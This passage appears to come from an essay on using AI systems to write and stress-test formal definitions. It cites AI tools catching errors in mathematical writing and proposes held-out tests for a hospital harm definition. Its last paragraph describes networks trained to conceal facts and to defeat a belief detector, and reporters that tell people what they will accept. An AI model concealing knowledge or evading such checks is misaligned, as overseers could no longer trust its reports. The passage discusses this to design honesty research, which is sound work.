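There is some evidence that AI systems can do the criticism. Before a workshop in 2026, Buzzard had two models write an exposition of a standard construction in algebra. A tool from the company Logos found a false claim that Buzzard had missed when he read the text, and it produced an explicit counterexample. Aleph found that one of its two theorems about the cryptographic function didn't need an assumption that people had included. Both findings could be checked mathematically, so neither shows that an AI system can find the mistakes in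 a definition of harm.

A better test would hold back whole kinds of cases. AI systems could write a definition of harm for the hospital using only cases about medicines, freeze its defaults and utilities, and then apply it to consent forms and appointment letters. Doctors who hadn't seen the definition would judge the same documents, while a separate AI system searched for harmful ones that the definition permits. If each round of repairs sharply reduced the number of such documents, including in kinds of cases the definition's writers hadn't seen, the definition would capture something general. If every new kind of case produced as many failures as the last, that would support Waismann's view that better definitions don't remove open texture.

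To test an AI-written definition of belief for use in theorems about honesty, researchers could train networks to know certain facts and conceal some of them, without telling the AI systems writing the definition which facts these are. A successful definition would let researchers identify the concealed facts from each network's internals and distinguish a reporter that translates the network's knowledge from one that predicts what people will accept. It would also have to work on networks trained to defeat it, because otherwise it couldn't support a theorem about a system that might be dishonest.
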